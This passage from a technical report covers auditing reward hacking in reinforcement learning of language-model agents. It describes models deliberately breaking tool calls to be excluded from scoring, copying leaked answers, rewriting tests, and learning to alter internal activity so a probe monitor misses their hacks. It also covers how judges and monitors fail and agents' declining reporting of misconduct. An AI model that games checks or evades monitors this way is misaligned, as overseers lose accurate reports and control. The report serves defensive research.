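Shared code needs a new audit after every change, before training resumes. The developer should run the automatic checks and audit the random sample in every round, whatever earlier rounds found. The developer should also repeat the attacks and recompute the whole ranking when adding environments, giving agents new tools or longer time limits, or starting to train a stronger model.

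## Repairing a definition once an escape is found

When an audit finds an escape, the auditor first confirms it on the raw logs, then estimates how much of the past gain came from it. These steps come before the repair because a developer who patches first may never learn how much of the earlier progress was real. The developer then chooses a repair, the auditor rescores earlier results under the new definition, and someone repeats the attack.

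In an invented case based on Composer's broken tool calls, a coding model trains under a definition that drops every episode with an unreadable call. The table covers 1,000 launched episodes for each of two versions.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 380 | 420 |
| Failed | 570 | 330 |
| Dropped | 50 | 250 |
| Reported pass rate | 40% | 56% |

The auditor reads a random 100 of the later version's 250 dropped episodes. In 80 of them, the model sent a malformed call after its own tests had failed. In the other 20, the call was valid and the parser had a bug. That suggests the model caused about 200 of the 250 drops and the parser about 50. Parser bugs caused all 50 of the earlier version's drops.

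If the 200 count as failures, the later version's pass rate is 420 out of 950, or 44%. The gain is then about 4 points instead of 16, so the escape produced roughly three-quarters of the reported improvement. With a sample of 100, the corrected rate could be from about 43% to 45%.

### Five possible repairs

The developer can count the excluded cases, penalize them, narrow the exclusion, cap the share of cases it covers, or leave it in place and monitor it. Suppose the model attempts one task ten times, passing four times, failing four times and breaking the call itself twice. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the old definition gives each failure an advantage of −0.5 and each broken call 0, so the model gains 0.5 by breaking a call instead of failing.

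| Repair | Rule in this case | Gain from breaking a call | Later version's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Every dropped episode becomes a failure | 0 | 42% |
| Price | Every dropped episode gets a reward of −0.2 | −0.2 | 42% |
| Narrow | The trainer drops only parser faults | 0 | 44% |
| Cap | The trainer drops at most 5% of episodes, chosen at random from those with unreadable calls, and fails the rest | +0.09 | 44% |
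| Leave and monitor | Nothing changes, but an alarm sounds at 7% | +0.5 | 56% |

Counting excluded cases against the scored party is appropriate when that party causes nearly all of them. It requires no judgement about individual episodes, but here it would also penalize the model for 50 parser faults.

An excluded ending should get its own score when it is better or worse than an ordinary failure. A useful clarifying question deserves more than a failure and less than a pass, whereas a broken call wastes computing time and can reasonably score lower than a failure. The right score is hard to choose. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested penalties on arithmetic puzzles where the model can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test that checks it. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0 and a hack 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty,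 a hack earned 0.25 more than a failure. Hacking still fell below 20%, probably because the model could solve many of the puzzles and an honest solution earned more.

Narrowing the exclusion is appropriate when the evidence can separate deliberate cases from accidents. In this case, a second parser that the model can't touch could reread every rejected call. The model might then learn to write calls that the second parser accepts and the first rejects, so the developer should also fix the bug.

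A cap on exclusions is useful when nobody can tell deliberate faults from accidental ones but the normal accident rate is known. It works better for a hospital or a company, which can see its total approaching the limit, than for a model in training. A single training episode barely affects the overall share of exclusions, so each attempt still gains a little from a broken call. An accidental fault also has an 80% chance of counting as a failure.

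Leaving the exclusion alone makes sense if the model gains almost nothing by exploiting it. The alarm threshold of 7% is about three standard errors above the normal drop rate of 5% for 1,000 episodes. Monitoring alone is no longer enough because 25% of episodes are already being dropped. Narrowing the exclusion is the best choice here, and counting the dropped episodes is the fallback if the second parser proves unreliable.

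### Zero reward or exclusion for confirmed hacks

Developers face a similar choice when they confirm that an attempt passed by cheating. In most of Xiaomi's coding tasks, the system sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero and recomputes the group. IQuest Research, which released an open model for command-line work, reports in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) that it instead excludes confirmed hacks from training.

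Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, one of them by copying a leaked answer. These are the undivided advantages:

| Treatment | Honest pass | Honest failure | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Zero reward, group recomputed | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Hack excluded, group recomputed | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0 |

In reinforcement learning, excluding caught hacks from scoring creates a new exclusion that a model can exploit. A caught hack gets 0 and an honest failure gets −0.20, so a model that is about to fail does better by cheating even if it is certain to be caught. Any hacks the auditor misses still earn the full reward.

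Zero reward removes the benefit of being caught, but a model that is sure to fail still has nothing to lose by trying. If the auditor catches a share c of hacks, a hack earns 1 − c on average and an honest failure earns 0. A negative reward of −f for a caught hack removes this incentive when

f > (1 − c) / c

With 90% detection, f has to be more than 0.11. With 50% detection, it has to be more than 1.

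It isn't clear that IQuest Research excludes hacks during reinforcement learning. *IQuest-Q1* discusses exclusion when describing audits of "collected trajectories", but doesn't name a training stage. It mentions two dangers there: contaminated data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example attempts, and misleading rewards in reinforcement learning. In its separate section on reinforcement learning, it says that penalties address reward hacking. The most natural reading is that the company removes hacks from the examples to be imitated and penalises them later, but *IQuest-Q1* doesn't say so directly.

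Exclusion is the right treatment for imitation, because the model learns only from the examples that remain and gains nothing from a removal. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which only about 190 (1.2%) were hacks. During later reinforcement learning, hacking peaked at 80% to 90% in two of the models. When the researchers removed the hacks before fine-tuning one of these two, its hacking stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other treatment they tried.

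Removing hacks can still bias the remaining examples. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so the deleted attempts probably came from harder puzzles. A developer can replace those attempts with honest solutions to the same puzzles.

There is also an argument for exclusion in reinforcement learning, because penalties can teach a model to fool the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalising flagged attempts with dropping them, using programming problems where a small model, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the tests. One detector was a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Under penalties, the model learned to change that activity so that the probe no longer recognised its hacks. This didn't happen when the trainer dropped flagged attempts, but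 the model still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise. With a language model as the detector, dropping had no benefit.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but in the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers while evading the probe. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which uses a different training method, also found that discarding harmful steps worked better than punishing them.

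The choice should therefore depend on how the developer confirms a hack. A file comparison can prove that the model edited a test, and the model can't easily fool it, so a penalty is appropriate. A probe is easier to evade and may be more valuable as a check that doesn't affect the reward. If the trainer drops the attempts a probe flags, the ledger should record them, because a rising share of dropped attempts would mean the model is using the new exclusion.

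### Securing the property

Zarov and colleagues concluded that a repair should secure the property they wanted instead of blocking exploits one by one, because blocking one often leads the model to another.

In some of their environments, agents must write a program from scratch in a given language. In the first violation they found, an agent that had to build a version of the database program Redis in Rust wrote a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. A jail was supposed to prevent this, but it couldn't start under the sandbox's settings, and the grader silently ran the program without it.

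Removing Python would have stopped only that exploit. Another agent copied an existing Go library into its source under a new name. A third wrote a C compiler whose output called the established compiler gcc, and a fourth reimplemented the version-control program git but used an existing tool to merge files. Even a working jail would not have been enough, because an agent can compile an interpreter or a table of answers into its own program.

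The team therefore checks the source and the build before the program runs. For Rust, the main checks are:

- The compiler rejects code marked "unsafe", which could otherwise bypass the other checks.
- The finished program can't import functions that start other programs.
- It can link only to files from the new build, the official toolchain and a fixed list of system libraries.
- Its dependencies must be local or match recorded fingerprints, and can't run code during the build.
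- The build runs offline with a fixed toolchain.

These checks take a lot of work to write because each language needs its own set. OCaml, for example, has no option that bans unsafe code, so the team reads OCaml build files with a strict parser and rejects anything the parser doesn't recognise. The definition also excludes solutions from honest programmers who use unsafe Rust for speed.

The lookup table that beat every genuine C compiler needed a different repair. The goal there was a compiler that works on programs it hasn't seen. Changing how the test programs were written defeated that table, but Zarov and colleagues consider testing each build on new programs the complete fix, because an agent can't store answers to tests that don't exist yet.

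New tests make scores harder to compare. If a compiler passes 60% of 500 random programs, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of programs alone. A developer can use new programs for the reward and keep a secret, fixed set for comparing versions. The test generator also needs an audit, since any language feature that never appears in its tests is another exclusion.

### Rescoring and repeating the attack

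Once the new definition is ready, the auditor applies it to the stored episodes. In the invented case, the first published figure stays at 40% and the second falls from 56% to 44%. The developer should publish both the old and new series, mark the date of the change, and keep scoring some cases under both rules. If the old pipeline deleted the dropped episodes, the auditor can give only a range for the earlier results.

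Rescoring can also change which version looks best, so the developer should recheck any release chosen on the old score. The model itself may still tend to break calls after rescoring, so the safest course is to resume training from a version saved before the escape spread. The developer should also filter attempts from the affected period before anyone uses them as examples for another model.

Frequent repairs make a long training run hard to interpret. Zarov and colleagues repaired Avalon-M1's environments throughout training, so a change in average reward could have come from the model or from a fix. Regrading the same stored episodes after each fix shows how much of the change came from the fix.

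After a repair, auditors repeating the attack have to look for exploits other than the one that prompted the repair. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the puzzles from *Countdown-Code* with a detector that recognised only one hack, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in 2.0% of attempts and removed a rule from the test in 1.6%. With a penalty for the detected hack, the model stopped using it but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

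A developer who relied on that detector would have concluded that the repair had worked. The researchers saw the other hack because they also ran each answer against a test that the model couldn't edit. An auditor who repeats an attack needs a check that isn't part of the repair.

Ward and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the reward unchanged. They added two small sets of parameters to the model, let flagged attempts update only one set, and deleted that set after training. Hacking fell to nearly zero, including the kind the detector couldn't recognise. They tested this method with reinforcement learning only on puzzles and simple artificial tasks, so it may not work as well on long agentic ones.

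### What a repair costs

Stricter definitions also block honest work. This was one of the problems that led to fixes in 23 of Avalon-M1's environments. To limit such errors, Zarov and colleagues' system repeats a suspicious measurement before blocking anything and re-evaluates the block on every call, so a single bad reading can't ruin a session that may last five hours. Its network filter can also log what it would refuse without refusing it, so a developer can count the false alarms before turning the filter on.

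*MiMo-V2.6* describes audits of Xiaomi's coding tasks that can find tests that are too strict. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent judges every submission against the written task. If the auditing agent considers a failed submission correct, the developers review the test. The same audit would work on a repaired test. At a minimum, the old exploit should fail and a known honest solution should still pass.

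False alarms do more harm when they follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made random mistakes. They estimated that with a 90% accurate detector, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, even after false penalties. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit. A rule that wrongly blocks one programming style is therefore worse than one that blocks the same number of honest attempts at random, since training will discourage that style.

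Broader definitions can also punish bad luck. If a hospital has to count every return visit, it will be blamed when former patients are hurt in road accidents. In the invented training case, the parser bug might mainly affect calls that contain quotation marks. Counting all unreadable calls as failures would then teach the model to avoid quotation marks.

An exclusion should stay if the scored party can't cause it and a score wouldn't measure the party's work. IQuest Research applies a similar rule in reinforcement learning. It lets errors caused by the model affect training, masks environment faults unrelated to the model's behaviour, and doesn't use samples affected by a faulty grader. An exclusion can also stay if the scored party could cause it, but the repair would block honest work worth more than the party's gain. In both cases, the exclusion needs a log, a normal rate and a limit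 that triggers a new review. The 50 parser faults qualify until someone fixes the parser, after which any unreadable call should count.

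## Which checks hold up as training scales

Logging an exclusion adds about as little overhead per episode in a run of a million episodes as in a run of a thousand. Other checks need too many resources as training grows, or stop working because the model learns to produce whatever passes them. The table compares the main ones. A *planted exploit* is a weakness that the auditor adds on purpose, with code that records every use. A *trained auditor* is a classifier trained against an attacker to recognise hacks.

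| Check | Cost per episode | Human judgement | Can the policy influence the result? | What it misses | Reward or monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial policies | None during training | Little | No | Exits that pay only when used selectively | Neither, it screens environments |
| Hack agent | None during training | Some, to confirm exploits | No | Whatever the attacker is too weak to find | Neither, it screens environments |
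| Episode ledger | Almost none | Little | It can change the row, not the total | Hacks that earn a pass | Scores for endings can feed the reward, totals stay a monitor |
| State comparison | Low, but grows with the state | A lot, to list allowed changes | Not if the evidence is out of reach | Effects outside the snapshot | Reward |
| Running the work against a reference | Low | Some, to choose the inputs | Only through the work itself | Inputs that nobody tried | Reward, with fresh inputs |
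| Planted exploit | Low | Some, to design each one | Yes, by avoiding the plant | Every other exploit | Monitor |
| Model judge | From under a cent to tens of cents | Some, to measure its errors | Yes, through what it writes | Evidence outside the transcript | Reward only if another check stays out |
| Trained auditor | Low once trained | Some, to verify its examples | Yes, through its answers | Unfamiliar kinds of hack | Reward only if another check stays out |
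| Human review of a sample | High | A lot | Yes, if the work only looks right | Rare defects | Monitor |
| Independent outcome | Varies, often high | Often a lot | Only by changing the real result | Recent or small changes | Monitor |

Trivial policies and hack agents run without the model in training, so it can't influence their results. But the results go out of date, because a stronger model can use gaps that a weaker attacker couldn't, as Rajan's repeated attacks showed.

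The ledger adds little overhead because the scheduler already counts launches. A state comparison can be part of the reward because an agent that can't alter the evidence can pass only by leaving everything else alone. Its weakness is the list of allowed changes, as AppWorld's duplicate payment requests showed. Running the work and comparing it with a reference is similar, but a model can store the answers if the inputs never change.

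Human review takes about two hours per task for SWE-Bench Pro. Independent outcome measures should stay out of the reward so that they can reveal inflated gains, as NAEP scores did in Texas.

### How accurate model judges are

Rajan tested whether a language model could judge if a new test would block a known exploit, a question that running the code could settle. A language model wrote the tests, and a filter ran each one on the correct fix and discarded it if the fix failed. In one run, the correct fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The judge then assessed the remaining tests.

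Over three runs with the filter, the judge answered yes 68 times. Execution could check 42 of these verdicts, and 16 (38%) were wrong because the exploit passed the new test too. With so few verdicts, the true error rate could be between about 25% and 53%. The 38% covers only the judge's "yes" answers, but those answers lead a developer to stop repairing. In a run without the filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed, and execution confirmed only one of those fixes.

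Checks that run code can also go wrong. One of Rajan's own scripts applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests without reporting an error. An audit that runs code should stop whenever a patch doesn't apply in full.

Judges do better when they only have to say whether a transcript contains a hack. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. The best model reached an AUC of 0.962, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing would give 0.5. The two leading models with complete results classified about 93% of responses correctly and flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of clean ones as hacks.

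The four strongest models with complete results did worse on the two datasets where agents use tools over many turns, which is the kind of work that large training runs involve. They were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in topic, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. The benchmark itself excludes transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, while attempts in Xiaomi's training average at least 110,000.

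Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% is a problem when hacks are rare. If 500 of 25,000 attempts are hacks, the detector would raise about 540 false alarms, more than the number of hacks.

A transcript may not contain the evidence a judge needs to tell a hack from a legitimate run. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged runs using the task, the agent's transcript and the official result, but no records from outside the sandbox. It was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the transcripts in this sample were probably misleading as well as incomplete.

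*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that some judges wrongly assumed a run was harmless because the user in the transcript had agreed to it, and some dismissed hacks as poor engineering. The judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the clean transcripts, but a single judge's false-alarm rate could be much higher, since this figure leaves out transcripts that only some judges flagged.

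Other problems produce no suspicious text. In a cricket-betting environment used to train Avalon-M1, agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues think the model may have remembered match results from its earlier training. They could notice this possibility only because they had the market as an outside comparison.

### Planting exploits whose use can be verified

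Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid needing a judge by building the exploits themselves. They route every action through a wrapper around an existing text game, such as Wordle, and give the agent a small simulated file system. For each planted exploit, a fixed rule takes the current situation and the agent's action and returns 1 if the action uses the exploit and 0 if it doesn't.

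They planted four kinds of exploit in 21 games and tested 12 models. For most combinations of model and game, they ran five trajectories of three games each. The rates below are averages over the models.

| Planted exploit | What triggers the flag | Trajectories with a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file with the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Using the bug in play | 34.8% |
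| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | Writing text into it | 3.8% |

The overall average was 17.2%. In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games became harder. Forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. When models kept their memory over ten games of Wordle, they often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. An audit of single short games would have missed much of this.

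The flag reliably detects the action but not the reason for it, so an agent that opens the answer file out of curiosity counts as a hacker. The method also requires someone to write each planted bug by hand, in a game that has no other bugs.

Roth and colleagues also report a "hack-free win rate", the share of wins among games without a hack. Because this metric excludes hacked games, an agent can raise it by hacking games it would otherwise lose. Suppose an agent would honestly win 50 of 100 games, but hacks in 30 of the games it would lose. Its hack-free win rate rises from 50% to 71% (50 of 70), although its honest ability hasn't changed. The auditor should publish the number of hacked games next to this rate, or replay those games with the exploit removed.

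*BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants shortcuts, in machine-learning tasks, but uses two language models to judge whether an agent's improvement was genuine. They classed 57.1% of runs as hacks. This rate can't be compared directly with the 17.2%, because the tasks differ and the judges' errors affect the count.

Planted exploits can also test a judge. If agents use a planted exploit in 200 episodes and the judge flags 130 of them, its sensitivity to that exploit is 65%. Planted exploits should stay in separate test episodes that don't update the model. In training, rewarding the use of one would teach the model to hack, and penalizing it would teach the model to avoid that particular exploit.

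### Training an auditor against an attacker

A planted exploit has to be designed in advance. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train an attacker to find weaknesses in a reward model. They call it the Hacker. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

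reward model's score + 0.5 × log A

with a further penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. An answer that the Auditor considers genuine loses nothing, because log 1 is 0, but one with A = 0.01 loses about 2.3. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that score well and also look genuine. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's answers, including old ones that it failed to recognise.

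The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a separate model with the reward

gated reward = reward model's score × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the gate is. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. This works only if scores can't be negative. If a bad answer scores −2, a low A raises its reward towards zero, so looking like a hack would become an escape.

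In coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning produced hacks in 56.9% of answers, and the gate reduced this to 18.4%. The share of problems solved on held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples, without a gate, reduced the hack rate to 32.3%. But the rate before any reinforcement learning was 3.8%, so the gated model still learned to hack. GPT-4 classified the hacks, so the hack rates also depend on a model judge.

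The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82 across three kinds of hack: flattery, needlessly long answers and cheating on coding tests. An Auditor trained on flattery worked fairly well on needlessly long answers, and vice versa. Transfer to or from coding was weak, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. A developer would therefore need a new Auditor for each very different kind of task.

Beigi and colleagues also report false-alarm rates of 4.4% to 6.8% and miss rates of 5.2% to 8.6%. These look too low for the reported AUCs. For coding, a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 5.2% imply an AUC of at least 0.944 × 0.948 = 0.89, but the reported AUC is 0.84. The two results can't both come from the same set of answers, so the error rates may come from an easier set.

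The Auditor reads a frozen reward model, so the model in training can evade it by writing different answers but not by changing its own internal activity. Beigi and colleagues expect ordinary training to put less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did, but they tested this only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on short tasks.

### Screening before training and auditing during it

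Screening can remove an exploit before the model earns a reward from it. Auditing during training finds an exploit only after the model has used it, but it draws on far more attempts. Xiaomi used both, and after its hack agent could find no more exploits, its grader still confirmed some hacks in training, though their share stayed below 2%. If that is a share of all attempts, one training step could include up to about 500 confirmed hacks.

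The logged share of 2% also depends on which hacks the grader can detect. The rule in *MiMo-V2.6* covers only external or leaked answers, so the grader might not count an attempt that special-cased the tests. The grader also never examines groups where every attempt passed. Assuming no false alarms, the true share would be 3.3% if the grader caught 60% of hacks, and 5.7% if it caught only 35%, as the judge in *BenchShield* did. Xiaomi's grader can inspect the repository and run tests, so it probably catches more than a judge that sees only a transcript.

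Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training Avalon-M1, but they found so many problems during training that they call the policy "the most thorough auditor". They may have found so many partly because training produced much more evidence. Neither team reports how many problems each method found in the same environments, so we can't tell how much better one method is than the other.

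The two methods work best together. Screening should cover every known exploit, because repeating an old attack takes little effort. Each new exploit found in training should be added to the next screening.

### Why a check loses value as a reward

When a check feeds into the reward, training discourages the hacks the check detects and reinforces the ones it misses. The check therefore gets worse at finding hacks, even though nobody has changed it.

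The table gives an invented example. The rewarded check initially recognises 95% of 1,000 hacks. In each round of training, the number of hacks of the recognised kind halves and the number of the missed kind doubles. A second check, which has no effect on the reward, finds 70% of each kind.

| Round | Recognised by the rewarded check | Missed by it | Share recognised | Found by the second check |
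|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 950 | 50 | 95% | 700 |
| 1 | 475 | 100 | 83% | 403 |
| 2 | 238 | 200 | 54% | 306 |
| 3 | 119 | 400 | 23% | 363 |

Hacking fell by 48% overall but rose in the last round. A developer who looked only at the rewarded check would think it had fallen by 87%. The second check is less accurate at the start, but it shows both the smaller fall and the rise.

Wong and colleagues similarly conclude that a check's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works in the reward.

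Some checks keep most of their value when they are used in the reward, because passing them requires the behaviour the developer wants. For example, a program that gives the right output on newly generated inputs does at least that part of the job. A judge's approval loses more of its value, because the model can earn it by making bad work look good.

A check held out of training stays useful only if it fails in different ways from the rewarded check. Two prompts to the same judge would probably miss many of the same hacks. As with any independent outcome, the developer also shouldn't use the held-out check to choose which version to release, though it can still prompt an investigation. If that leads to a new penalty, the developer should base it on other evidence where possible, such as file changes or a repeated run.

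A check can weaken during training even when nobody rewards the weakening. Zarov and colleagues tested whether Avalon-M1's agents would report misconduct to human overseers. Reporting declined persistently during training in two of three scenarios, although the agents almost always refused to take part in the harm themselves. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. A developer who relies on agents to report each other should therefore keep measuring whether they do.

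### Long tasks and groups of agents

Longer episodes leave fewer attempts for detecting a change in the error rate. With 25,000 attempts before and after a change, a rise in errors from 2.0% to 2.4% is about three standard errors. If each attempt takes ten times as much computing and the computing budget stays the same, there are only 2,500 attempts on each side, and the error rate would have to reach about 3.4% for the rise to be equally clear. The auditor can pool attempts from several training steps, but then detects the rise later.

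Adding agents doesn't solve this, because the agents in an Avalon-M1 episode share a workspace, a message board and one total reward. Nine transcripts from the same episode are therefore much closer to one observation than to nine. One agent's exploit can also raise every other agent's reward.

Judges have more chances to make mistakes in a long episode. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless command in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, an episode with 1,000 harmless commands has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Judges therefore need to identify the suspicious command so that someone can check it quickly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench to test this ability. The judge receives the full record of a long research task, with numbered commands, and has to identify which ones were part of a hack.

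State comparisons also get harder, because a long project can legitimately change thousands of files and nobody can list every allowed change in advance. The auditor can instead protect a smaller set of files and totals, and take snapshots at several points to help find when damage happened. With several agents, the log should also record which agent made each change. Zarov and colleagues fixed 24 environments where agents interfered with each other through shared files, counters or graders. In such environments, a bad final state might come from bad timing rather than any one agent's decision.

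Independent outcomes can arrive too late to guide training. Cursor's live training cycle takes about five hours, while the study of new apps measured their use over three months. A developer who released a version after every cycle would release more than 400 in that time. Developers can partly make up for the delay by using faster outcomes, such as whether users undo an edit within a day, but they still need the slower outcome to test whether the faster one predicts it.

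### What gets cheaper

Checking a definition takes less work per episode as training grows, because the developer runs the checks once and uses the environment many times. This applies to checks that use trivial policies, hack agents and planted exploits, and to a trained auditor, which took Beigi and colleagues about 72 hours on eight graphics processors. But the developer has to repeat this work whenever they add a new kind of environment or a stronger model makes the old attack too weak.

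The cost of a model judge grows with the number of attempts it reads. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6*, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went to the grader. If the budget covers the 30 steps in the published timeline, the grader cost roughly 44 cents per attempt, which also paid for ranking correct patches by quality. Rajan's audit of 400 attempts from Open-SWE-Traces cost about 0.6 cents per attempt in model fees, but it examined only the submitted patches. Judges will probably get cheaper as models do, though longer transcripts raise the cost.

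The number of episodes people must review depends on the precision they want, not on the size of the run. If reviewers find no defect in a random sample of 150 episodes, the upper bound on its frequency is 2%, whether the run has 25,000 episodes or 750,000. But 2% is 500 episodes in the smaller run and 15,000 in the larger one, which gives the model many more chances to learn from the defect. To keep the bound at 500 episodes in the larger run, reviewers would need to check about 4,500 episodes and find no defect. At two hours each, that would take 9,000 hours, so human review alone can't keep rare exploits out of a large run.
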